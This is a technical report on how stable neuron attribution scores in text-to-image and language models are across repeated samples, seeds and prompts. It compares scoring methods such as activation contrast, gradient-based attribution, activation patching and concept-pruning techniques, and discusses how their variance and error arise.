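# Whether Neuron Attribution in Generative Models Is Stable Across Repeated Samples

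## What is attributed, and why another sample can change the answer

Neuron attribution is a group of methods for finding which internal units of a neural network contribute to a particular behaviour. In a generative model, which produces text, images or other media, that behaviour is often the expression of a concept, such as a parachute in a picture or a for loop in a program. The method scores every unit and returns the highest-scoring ones as the neurons for that concept. Researchers then treat the list as a description of the model, or switch the listed units off to change what the model produces.

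A generative model can express one concept in many different outputs. Two requests for a parachute, for example, produce different pictures, and the neuron ranking computed from one may differ from the ranking computed from the other. Attribution is stable across repeated samples to the extent that these rankings agree.

### Where the randomness enters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the program running it picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. In random sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the draw differs from the most probable token (greedy decoding is temperature zero).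 The seed controls the pseudorandom number generator behind those draws (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). A different draw early on changes the text from which the network computes all later probabilities.

Diffusion and flow-matching text-to-image models turn random noise into a picture through repeated corrections. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one notation for both families. The state at time t is a mixture, zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε, where z₀ is a compressed representation of a clean image, ε is Gaussian noise, and αₜ and σₜ set the amount of each. The network receives zₜ, the time and the text prompt. A diffusion model usually predicts the noise in the mixture, while a flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the state. A sampler uses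 the prediction to take one step towards less noise, and after the last step a decoder turns the clean representation into pixels. The same network runs at every step, so each neuron has many activations per image.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes flow matching as a process in which each new state is the old state plus the step length times the velocity. This rule has no random term, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. Some diffusion samplers also add fresh noise during generation, and the seed then determines both the starting noise and the added noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) swapped the seed partway through generation and found that the picture followed the initial noise, while the later noise had no visible effect. The experiment used DDIM, a sampler that in its usual setting adds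 no noise between steps, so the finding may not extend to samplers that do.

The seed affects an image's style and composition. For the same paper, the researchers generated about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds and some 22,000 prompts, and trained a classifier that could identify the seed from an image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale images whatever the prompt, and others tended to add a border. With the seed fixed, an object kept roughly the same place and size when only the adjective in the prompt changed. The seed can also affect whether the image matches the prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on prompts such as those asking for four of some object against a given background, and found that one seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 while another gave 3. Someone who varies the prompt but always sets the seed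 to zero is therefore comparing images that share a good deal besides the concept.

### Neuron, activation, concept, score

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward (MLP) blocks. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process each position separately. In this report, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. At each position, it combines its inputs according to its weights, applies a nonlinear function, and outputs a single number, its activation. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses the word this way for OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on program code that has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in all.

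For images, Li and colleagues define a concept as a content category, identity or visual attribute that a text can describe and a viewer can recognise in the picture. Defining a concept in code takes more care, because the word "for" opens a loop in Python but also appears in comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), in comments and inside names. To find the neurons that respond to the loop, Wilam subtracts the response that the word alone produces elsewhere. If he had defined the concept more broadly, he would have identified different neurons, even without repeated sampling.

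An attribution score estimates how much a neuron contributes to the concept or to the output. It can differ a lot from the neuron's activation, because later layers may cancel the effect of a strongly active neuron, while a weakly active one may still change the result. Some methods compute the score from activations alone, others from gradients or from the effect of switching the neuron off.

### One word for different units

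*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) defines a "concept neuron" as a single weight in the key-value attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The aim is to make the model draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. A weight qualifies if shrinking it towards zero lowers a loss that measures how well the model reproduces that cat while keeping its ability to draw cats in general. Setting the selected weights to zero makes the cat appear, whereas zeroing units in an ablation experiment is usually meant to make something disappear.

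At the other end of the scale, Li and colleagues define a "Unit Neuron" in their method, CeFlune, as a whole linear module, which consists of a weight matrix and a bias vector that together turn one list of numbers into another. They compare it to a voxel in a brain scan, a small volume of tissue that holds many cells, and state that each module contains many neurons in the ordinary sense.

| Study | What "neuron" means | Model | What varies between samples |
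|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | one hidden unit of an MLP block | OpenCoder-1.5B | the unit's activation |
| Liu and colleagues | one weight in a key-value attention layer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | the gradient at that weight; the trained weight itself stays the same |
| Li and colleagues | one linear module | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3 and others | the module's response at each generation step |

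Stability in one of these units does not imply stability in another. Suppose a module has 1,000 output neurons. In one picture, 50 of them respond to the parachute, and in the next, a different 50 respond with the same total strength. The score summed over the module is the same for both pictures, but the two sets of neurons do not overlap. Similarly, a neuron sums many weighted inputs, so its response can stay steady while the importance of individual weights changes.

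Some of the most careful work on variance concerns circuits, which are sets of model components and the connections between them that are supposed to carry out a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) score these connections rather than neurons or weights. Their statistical reasoning also applies to neurons, but their numerical results do not.

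### A list of neurons is an estimate

Méloux and colleagues describe a component's importance as a random variable, because it depends on which input the researcher happened to use and which altered input they compared it with. Let sᵢ(x) be the score of neuron i on sample x. Researchers usually want the average score over all samples that express the concept, μᵢ = E[sᵢ(x)], but they can't run them all. Instead, they take n samples, compute each neuron's mean score over those n, and keep the k neurons with the highest means. The published list is an estimate from those samples, even when the paper presents it as a fact about the model.

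Cutting the ranking off at k adds to the instability. Suppose two neurons have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each score varies independently across samples, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The neuron with the lower true average ranks higher 47% of the time on a single sample, 24% of the time when scores are averaged over 100 samples, and about 1% of the time with 1,000. If the cut-off lies between the two, the list can change even when the measured averages barely do. Among 147,456 neurons, many will usually be close to any cut-off.

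More samples solve this problem only if everyone agrees on the population they come from. Wilam stresses that the researcher chooses this population. Using a few hand-written prompts means fixing every surrounding factor without saying so, while using passages from real code leaves all of those factors uncontrolled. Wu and colleagues found that different prompt templates (sentences with slots for changing words) tend to activate different circuits for what a human would call the same task. If neurons behave the same way, an attribution averaged over many templates may not match the attribution for any single prompt, and adding samples would only estimate that average more precisely.

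The spread also has two possible sources that the final list does not separate. The model may really use different units on different samples, or the scoring method may add error. Méloux and colleagues found both in their circuits. The effects varied between inputs even when computed exactly, and a fast approximation added more noise.

### Four questions about repetition

The same input can usually be made to give the same score. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons of vision models using generated images, seeds its image generator so that a concept always yields the same images and the same average activations. But the paper also describes an evaluation routine that skips images that already exist and does not reset the generator between concepts, so changing the order of the concepts changes the images and the scores.

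Rounding can also change the text a model generates. It can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the workload. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model selects. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, at temperature zero, a model can produce different text from the same prompt when it processes the prompt alone and when it processes it in a batch with others. Yuan and colleagues ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With greedy decoding, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition across these combinations was about 9 percentage points in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

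For attribution, this matters most when the output has to be generated again. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) studies a fault in which a model repeats itself endlessly. The researchers collected eight such loops from the 31B version of Google's Gemma 4 in one software library and regenerated them in another that could compute gradients. Two of the eight no longer looped, so the researchers had to drop them before scoring any neurons. Scoring a saved text avoids this problem, leaving only the rounding within the scoring pass.

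The question is whether a neuron gets the same score under a new seed, when the prompt, model and attribution method are fixed and only the random draws during generation change. This applies to image generators and to text that a model writes itself. It doesn't apply when the researcher supplies finished text and reads the activations, as Wilam does, because the model samples nothing.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways that attribution results can vary between prompts. Resampling variance is the change in the result when a new batch of prompts comes from the same distribution, for instance the same sentence frame with other nouns. Rephrasing variance is the change when the wording itself is different. A list of neurons can be stable under resampling but still change under rephrasing.

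*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined whether neurons in separately trained models activate for the same inputs, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked this during the training of five models from scratch. In this literature, a "seed" fixes random choices in training, such as the initial weights, not the sampling of outputs from a finished model. The neurons identified also change as a single model trains. Wilam points out that a list taken from one checkpoint, a saved stage of training, describes only that checkpoint.

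Stability across repeated samples means that the neurons attributed to a concept stay the same when the seed and prompt change but the trained model does not. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead starts from one neuron and measures whether an algorithm still assigns it the same concept when the test data are redrawn. A neuron could keep the label "parachute" in every draw and still drop out of the top hundred neurons for parachutes in half of them.

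### What depends on the answer

How stable an attribution needs to be depends on its use. For editing, an unstable ranking is good enough to propose candidate neurons, provided the edits are then tested. The study of repetition loops sought neurons whose alteration stops the looping, and the rankings varied substantially from one loop to the next. But attribution served only to propose candidates. The evidence for the edits came from complete generations with the edit in place, held-out prompts, and comparisons with matched control edits.

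To remove a concept from a model, localization must also find the modules that carry it only under some seeds. Li and colleagues update only the modules that their localization selects and freeze the rest, so a module that carries the concept only under unsampled seeds stays unchanged. They average each module's response over several seeds before selecting, which makes the selection depend less on any one seed. But averaging can also hide a module that matters in a few images and is inactive in the rest, and if that module is left unchanged, the concept may still appear in those few images.

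Claims about how a model works need the most stability. The claim that certain neurons carry the for loop is about for loops in general, so it is in doubt if attribution on a second sample of prompts yields different neurons. Méloux and colleagues name safety auditing and regulatory compliance as areas where an unstable result can create unjustified confidence in a model. Wu and colleagues conclude that when a circuit is adjusted to change a model's behaviour, which is called steering, nobody can reliably predict the effect on a template that was not used to find the circuit.

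## Scoring the neurons behind a concept

The way a method computes the score sᵢ(x) determines what each extra sample costs and which differences between samples can affect the result.

### Activation contrast

The simplest score subtracts a neuron's mean activation without the concept from its mean activation with it:

sᵢ = (1/n₁) Σ aᵢ(x) − (1/n₀) Σ aᵢ(x′)

Here x runs over n₁ samples that express the concept, and x′ over n₀ samples that do not. The researcher first reduces each neuron's activations in a sample to one number, usually the mean or the maximum. A single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) gives the activations of all neurons. For text, scoring with a hundred samples that express the concept and a hundred that do not therefore takes two hundred passes, however many neurons the model has.

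If the samples with the concept and those without it are independent, the variance of the score is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀, where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the activation with and without the concept, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of samples. Collecting more samples with the concept therefore does little good if the comparison set stays small. It helps more to pair each concept sample with one that differs only in the concept. The variance of the difference within a pair is then σ₁² + σ₀² − 2c, where c is the covariance between the partners' activations. Anything that raises both activations by the same amount cancels.

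Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, use such pairs to remove a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without retraining it. To remove Van Gogh's style, they write prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", one pair for each of several common objects. They reset the seed before every run, so both prompts start from the same noise. They then score the weights in the second matrix of each of the model's 16 feed-forward blocks, where the weight Wᵢⱼ carries the activation of hidden neuron j to output i:

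Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖hⱼ‖₂

The term ‖hⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of neuron j's activations over all prompts and image positions at one generation step. A weight counts as "skilled" if its score on the concept prompts is in the top k% of its row of the matrix and higher than its score on the reference prompts. Chavhan and colleagues repeat this test over the early generation steps and set every weight that qualified at any of those steps to zero. For most concepts, the first 10 of 50 steps were enough.

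The size of the weight is the same for both sets of prompts, so the comparison depends only on whether neuron j has a larger norm with the concept than without it. A neuron that is 1% more active passes, just like one that is ten times as active, and a new set of prompts could easily reverse the narrow cases. Squaring also gives a few large activations a lot of influence, since one activation of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred activations of 1. The method combines the steps by taking a union, so a weight that qualifies by chance at one step stays on the list. Because the seed is reset, the scores also don't show how the result would change under another seed.

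Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, keep the spread of activations as part of the result. Their method, NeuronLens, works on language models, and its "neuron" is one component of a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each component and concept, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation over all training samples labelled with the concept. They then assign the concept to a range of activations rather than to the whole component:

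[μ − τσ, μ + τσ], with τ = 2.5

For a normal distribution, this range covers about 98.8% of the samples. Haider and colleagues use ranges because different concepts share many of the same units. They rank the units by their highest activations, and in GPT-2 they compared the top 30% for positive film reviews with the top 30% for negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random selections of that size.

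A component whose activation varies more between samples gets a wider range, so NeuronLens records some of the instability that an average would leave out. The range is still an estimate, however. With only two samples, σ is half the gap between the activations, and the range extends 1.25 times the gap on either side of the midpoint, so it will be much too narrow if the two activations happen to be close. The components to examine are still chosen by ranking their activations rather than by these ranges, and that ranking, like any other, can change with the samples.

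### Gradient times activation

Activation contrast takes no account of the output. To include it, the researcher chooses a single number M that the model computes, such as the log-probability of the next token in a loop. The gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ is the rate at which M changes as neuron i's activation changes. Multiplying the two gives the score

sᵢ(x) = aᵢ(x) · ∂M/∂aᵢ

which estimates how much M would fall if the neuron output zero. One forward pass and one backward pass (which computes gradients from the output back towards the input) score every neuron on one sample. Both factors can vary between samples. The gradient depends on the rest of the network's state, so a neuron's score can change even when its activation does not.

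The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose M is the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the neuron's activation, and a is 6. The probability is 0.998 and the gradient is about 0.0025, so the score, which is the activation times the gradient, is only 0.015. Yet setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability by 0.498, to 0.5.

Integrated gradients corrects this by adding up gradients along a path rather than using the gradient at one point. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used it to find neurons in BERT, a model that fills in masked words, that help it complete a factual statement. They move a neuron from zero to its actual activation āᵢ and follow the gradient of P, the probability of the correct answer:

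Attrᵢ(x) = āᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αāᵢ) dα

P′ is the derivative of P with respect to this neuron's activation. When only this neuron's activation changes, the integral equals P(āᵢ) − P(0), the exact effect of setting the activation to zero. In the example above, that gives 0.498. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass.

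Neurons that score above a threshold become the candidate "knowledge neurons" for that fact. The averaging runs over points on the path for a single prompt, so it doesn't account for differences between prompts. To handle these, Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons shared by a certain percentage of the prompts, as the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes.

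### Three neurons and two samples

An invented example shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. It has three neurons, A, B and C, and two samples that express the concept. Each is paired with a sample that lacks the concept, and in both samples without it the activations are 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, sample 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Activation, sample 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
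| Gradient, sample 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, sample 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Activation contrast, sample 1 | **5** | 1 | 1 |
| Activation contrast, sample 2 | **7** | 1 | 3 |
| Activation contrast, mean | **6** | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation, sample 1 | 0.6 | **3.0** | 1.0 |
| Gradient × activation, sample 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **2.0** |
| Gradient × activation, mean | 0.7 | **1.8** | 1.5 |

Activation contrast ranks A first in both samples. Gradient times activation ranks B first on average, although C ranks first in the second sample. B's activation is 3 in both samples, so its score falls from 3.0 to 0.6 only because its gradient falls.

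Activation contrast is the more stable of the two methods because it gives the same result in both samples, but A has little influence on the output in either one. B's activation is 2 even when the concept is absent, so much of its score reflects activity that occurs without the concept. Gradient times activation measures a contribution to M, which is a contribution to the concept only if M isolates the concept or the calculation subtracts a baseline.

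### Ablation, patching and the error of the shortcut

Ablation measures the effect directly. The researcher sets one neuron to zero or to an average, runs the model again and records the change in M. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with the value it takes on a second, altered input, such as the same sentence with another name. If a is the original activation and a + δ the replacement, the effect is

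Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Setting the neuron to zero is the case δ = −a. The result is exact for that sample and that replacement, apart from rounding, but each neuron requires its own run. For the 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a hundred prompts would take about 14.7 million forward passes. In an image generator that takes 50 steps, measuring the effect on the finished picture takes 50 passes for each combination of neuron and seed. With a fixed compute budget, testing more neurons therefore means using fewer samples for each.

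Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with one backward pass per input, plus the forward passes that supply the activations. It assumes that M changes in a straight line as the activation changes:

Δ̂ = ∂M/∂a · δ

With δ = −a, this is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. If δ is instead the activation in the partner without the concept minus the activation in the concept sample, the formula combines the two scores in the example above. Ignoring the sign, the mean scores are then 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for C, so C ranks first. A different neuron therefore ranks first under each of three reasonable scores, even though the data are the same.

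Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far the shortcut departs from exact patching in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the altered input swaps the names. The others were to continue a range of years with a later year and to complete factual statements. For these, the altered input has a random token in one position. Zhang and Wang found that the error depends heavily on which unit they patched:

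| Unit patched | Model | Median error | After second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
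| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Output of a whole MLP block | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

This report defines activation as the value after the nonlinear function, so the low figures of 4% to 6% for neurons are the relevant ones. But they come from replacing activations with those from another input, and setting an activation to zero can be a larger change. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% with a random token swapped in and 18.3% with the activation set to zero. The neuron figures may therefore understate the error in scores used to estimate the effect of ablation.

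The error comes from curvature. A Taylor expansion gives

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Zhang and Wang attribute most of this error to the rest of the network rather than to the nonlinear function at the patched unit. They report that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature f″(z), where z is the neuron's input and f its nonlinear function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with ½ f″(z)δ² made it worse, with errors above 750%.

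For MLP neurons, this explanation is doubtful. By the chain rule, the curvature of M with respect to the neuron's input z is M′(a)f″(z) + M″(a)f′(z)². The local correction they tested leaves out M′(a), the factor that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in M, so it is on the wrong scale and can even have the wrong sign. Their own measurements suggest that most of the error comes from the neuron's nonlinear function. Patching just after this function instead of just before it reduces the median error from about 35% to about 5%, and nothing else lies between those two points. Attribution patching for neurons is therefore better applied to the activation than to the input.

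The median error can be low even when errors near the top of a ranking are large. Zhang and Wang report the mean error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of true scores. In Gemma-2-2B, this error was 7.4% on the year task, 16.5% on the name task and 51.7% on factual statements. In GPT-2, exact patching ranked one head 7th on the name task. Attribution patching underestimated that head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a top-10 list would have left it out.

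These figures matter for repeated samples because the error varies with the prompts, which can add to the differences between rankings. Averaging over more prompts reduces random variation but not an error that goes in the same direction each time, so a ranking can be very stable and still wrong. The section on language models covers how much patching scores vary across inputs even when computed exactly.

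Zhang and Wang offer a check that does not need the exact answer. Their reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A value near 1 means the omitted term may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every head and neuron scoring above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose relative error exceeded 50%. But only 36% of the flagged units had an error that large, so the score works better for choosing which units to recheck than which to discard.

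Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives the second-order correction in the table, which takes about three times as much computation as attribution patching. The correction can overshoot when δ is large. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the top five heads from 22.3% to 47.5%, while dividing the change into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18.0%. For neuron activations, the correction changes very little, and Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching.

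Integrated gradients also reduces the error, but moving each unit separately takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of processor time per task for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with ten points on each path. The same model has 458,752 MLP neurons, which would need about 4.6 million backward passes per prompt. Moving all units together needs only ten passes, but the result mixes each unit's own effect with its interactions with the others.

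### Scores for individual weights

The same reasoning applies to weights, where only the gradient varies between samples. A weight acts at every position and generation step, and its gradient adds up the effects at all positions and steps included in M. A weight's score for a single image is therefore already a total over many uses. For a neuron, the researcher has to decide how to combine the values from different positions and steps.

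Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, begin with a score based on many ablations. Let J(c, w) measure how well a model with weights w generates concept c. The researcher sets a random selection of weights to zero, records J, repeats this many times and fits a linear model:

J ≈ b + Σ αᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if weight i was kept and 0 if it was removed. The coefficient αᵢ is the contribution of weight i averaged over many combinations of the other weights. Ablating one weight in an intact model cannot measure this average, because it misses cases where a second weight compensates for the loss of the first.

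The fit is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that needed 100,000 ablated versions of an image classifier, or 200,000 of a language model, to explain a single prediction. For a diffusion model, each version would also have to go through the generation process. Their method, CAD, therefore never performs the fit, and uses a first-order approximation instead:

αᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

This needs one forward and one backward pass for a given image, step and noise draw. It also changes what the score means, because the gradient describes small changes around the intact model instead of averaging over combinations of missing weights. To check the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed small random sets of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times and found that the predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones. This supports the approximation for random sets,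 but the weights CAD selects are the extreme ones, where a linear estimate is most likely to fail.

A weight with a positive score promotes the concept, so removing it lowers J, while a weight with a negative score suppresses the concept. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores for "cassette player", the share of images that a classifier recognised as cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%.

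CAD's lists of promoting and suppressing weights come from different calculations rather than from opposite ends of one ranking. To find promoting weights, CAD generates images of the concept and defines J as the average squared distance between the noise the model predicts with the concept in the prompt and the noise it predicts with a neutral prompt. To find suppressing weights, it uses five real photographs of the object and defines J as the negative of the ordinary training loss. Both definitions average over images, generation steps and noise, so the average can be close to zero for a weight that promotes the concept in some images and suppresses it in others.

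*Cones* uses almost the same formula with a loss in place of J. Liu and colleagues call a weight θ a concept neuron if

θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

This formula expresses the earlier criterion that shrinking the weight lowers the loss L. CAD finds its suppressing weights using J = −L, where L is the training loss alone, so a positive value in *Cones* corresponds to a negative score in CAD. Apart from the extra term for other cats and the choice of layers, the "concept neurons" in *Cones* are the suppressing components in CAD, which also explains why zeroing them makes the cat appear.

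A weight that helps when slightly smaller may not help at zero, so Liu and colleagues check the criterion at K points. They start from the original value and shrink or enlarge the weight step by step according to the gradient:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ(1 − ρ · θₖ · ∂L/∂θₖ)

The constant ρ sets the step size. A weight qualifies if the sum of θₖ · ∂L/∂θₖ over all K points exceeds a threshold. The K points are values of the weight, not different images, so a large K does not mean that many samples support the result. In practice, Liu and colleagues use a faster version that learns a multiplier for each weight over 1,000 training steps, with two images per step. If each step uses fresh noise, as is usual in training diffusion models, the sum also averages over many noise draws. In most cases there are still only three to five photographs of the subject, and different photographs could give a different set of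 weights.

### Averaging the examples before scoring

Ablating n neurons separately on m examples takes about n × m forward passes. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) reduces this to about n by combining all the examples into one input. Its test on hate speech used 2,000 hateful sentences and GPT-2-large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons, or 184,320 in all. Separate ablations would have taken about 369 million passes, compared with about 184,000 for the combined input.

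They first run each sentence through the model and average the last layer's hidden states over its tokens. They then average these results over all N sentences to get a single concept vector, c. The model receives c as if it were the embedding (the input vector) of one word. Kavuri and colleagues set each neuron's contribution to zero in turn and add up the change in log-probability over a list T of words that represent the concept:

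Eᵢ = Σ_{t∈T} |log p₋ᵢ(t) − log p(t)|

Here p₋ᵢ(t) is the probability of word t without neuron i. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that makes hateful words more likely scores the same as one that makes them less likely. The calculation also sends the altered layer's output directly to the final step that produces word probabilities, so it misses any effect a neuron has through later layers.

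Averaging the inputs before scoring can give a different result from averaging the scores. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is 2 in one sentence and −2 in another, its average output is 1. But its average input is 0, so a method that averages first treats the neuron as inactive and gives it no score. Such a method could miss a neuron that responds strongly to half of the examples. An average of last-layer states also may not resemble anything the model normally receives as input.

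A single run of NEAT uses one vector and produces no separate scores for the 2,000 sentences, so it gives no measure of spread. To find out how stable the list is, a researcher has to split the sentences into groups, build a concept vector from each and repeat the full set of ablations for each vector. Ten groups take ten times as much computation, which is still far less than ablating every neuron on every sentence would take.

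The table lists what each method does by default, with "neuron" in its usual sense.

| Method | Unit scored | Samples used by default | Built-in averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation contrast | neuron | two sets, with and without the concept | mean over each set |
| ConceptPrune | one weight in a feed-forward block | paired prompts, one pair per object, with the seed reset each time | norm over prompts and image positions; union over early steps |
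| NeuronLens | one component of a hidden state | all training samples labelled with the concept | mean and standard deviation over samples |
| Gradient × activation | neuron | one | none |
| Integrated gradients (knowledge neurons) | neuron | one prompt | over points on the path, not over prompts |
| Ablation | neuron, or any other component | one | none |
| Activation patching and attribution patching | neuron, or any other component | one pair of inputs | none |
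| *Cones* | one weight in a key-value attention layer | usually three to five photographs | sum over K values of the weight |
| CAD, promoting weights | one weight | a set of generated images | mean over images, steps and noise |
| CAD, suppressing weights | one weight | five real photographs | mean over images, steps and noise |
| NEAT | neuron | 2,000 sentences | over tokens and sentences, before scoring |

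## Choosing what to repeat and what to hold fixed

Before repeating an attribution, a researcher has to decide what counts as another sample. The narrowest change is to use a new seed for the same image prompt or, for a language model, to sample a new continuation of the same text. A wider change is to rewrite the prompt, or to keep its wording and replace what surrounds the concept, such as the landscape under a parachute or the code around a loop. The widest change is to replace the whole dataset.

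Measured stability depends on what is repeated. When Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from repeated runs, the average Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples of one dataset, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The three averages are not fully comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrased version. The low bootstrap figure is surprising, since two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size.

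### A model of the score

A simple model splits the score of neuron i, for prompt p and seed r, into four parts:

sᵢ(p, r) = μᵢ + uᵢ(p) + vᵢ(r) + eᵢ(p, r)

Here μᵢ is the neuron's mean for the concept, uᵢ(p) is the effect of the prompt, and vᵢ(r) is the effect of the seed. The last term, eᵢ(p, r), covers everything else, mainly the way a seed acts differently under different prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a larger model of this kind for test scores, with extra terms for the test question, the model and the temperature. If the effects are independent, their variances add. With P prompts that all use the same R seeds, the variance of a neuron's average score is

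σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(seed)/R + σ²(rest)/(PR)

Adding seeds therefore does not reduce the first term. The table compares five ways to allocate 100 images for one neuron, using invented variances of 0.09 for prompts, 0.04 for seeds and 0.16 for the rest.

| Design | Standard error of the average | Variation it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 seeds | 0.30 | seed and rest together, for that prompt only |
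| 100 prompts, 1 seed | 0.21 | prompt and rest together |
| 10 prompts, the same 10 seeds for each | 0.12 | prompt, seed and rest separately |
| 10 prompts, 10 new seeds for each | 0.10 | prompt separately; seed and rest together |
| 100 prompts, a new seed for each | 0.05 | only the total |

The last design is the best choice for someone who only wants an accurate list. Reusing the same seeds makes the list somewhat less accurate, but it lets a researcher identify where the variation comes from. Scores that share seeds are not independent, so a researcher who treats the 100 scores of the third design as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.05, less than half the true value. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political text, standard errors that ignored such shared effects were 53–70% too small.

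Reusing seeds makes sense for images because, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* showed in 2024, a seed has similar effects on style and composition under many prompts. In a language model, seed 7 gives the same random numbers for two prompts, but those numbers select unrelated words. This leaves no seed effect to estimate, only a prompt effect and variation between continuations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of test scores in this way and notes that more answers per question reduce only the variation between answers. He calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Lowering the temperature also reduces variation, but it changes the average, so neuron scores from greedy text apply to a different population of texts than scores from sampled text.

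The best balance between prompts and repeats depends on the variances, which a small pilot can estimate. On a multiple-choice test, Messing compared a plan based on such a pilot with asking every question three times. For the same number of model calls, asking three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based plan.

A single variance can also be too simple to describe all prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the sentence templates for one grammar task in GPT-2 fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped a lot within each group and hardly at all between them. Adding prompts from the same template would not reveal the second group. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant of a task, then tested it on the other variants. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour on the other's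 prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. In *Query Circuits* (2025), the search found no adequate circuit for one prompt but found adequate ones for paraphrases of it. All three results concern circuits, but they are a good reason to vary the wording in a study of neurons too.

### Whether the concept is present

An image generator may leave out something the prompt asked for, such as a parachute. The neurons for parachutes may then score low even if the attribution method works correctly. Suppose a share f of the images lacks the concept, and a neuron's score is lower by d on average in those images. The omissions lower the neuron's overall average by fd and add f(1 − f)d² to its variance. If f = 0.3, d = 1 and the variance is 0.09 both among images with the concept and among those without it, the total variance is 0.30, and 70% of it comes from the omissions.

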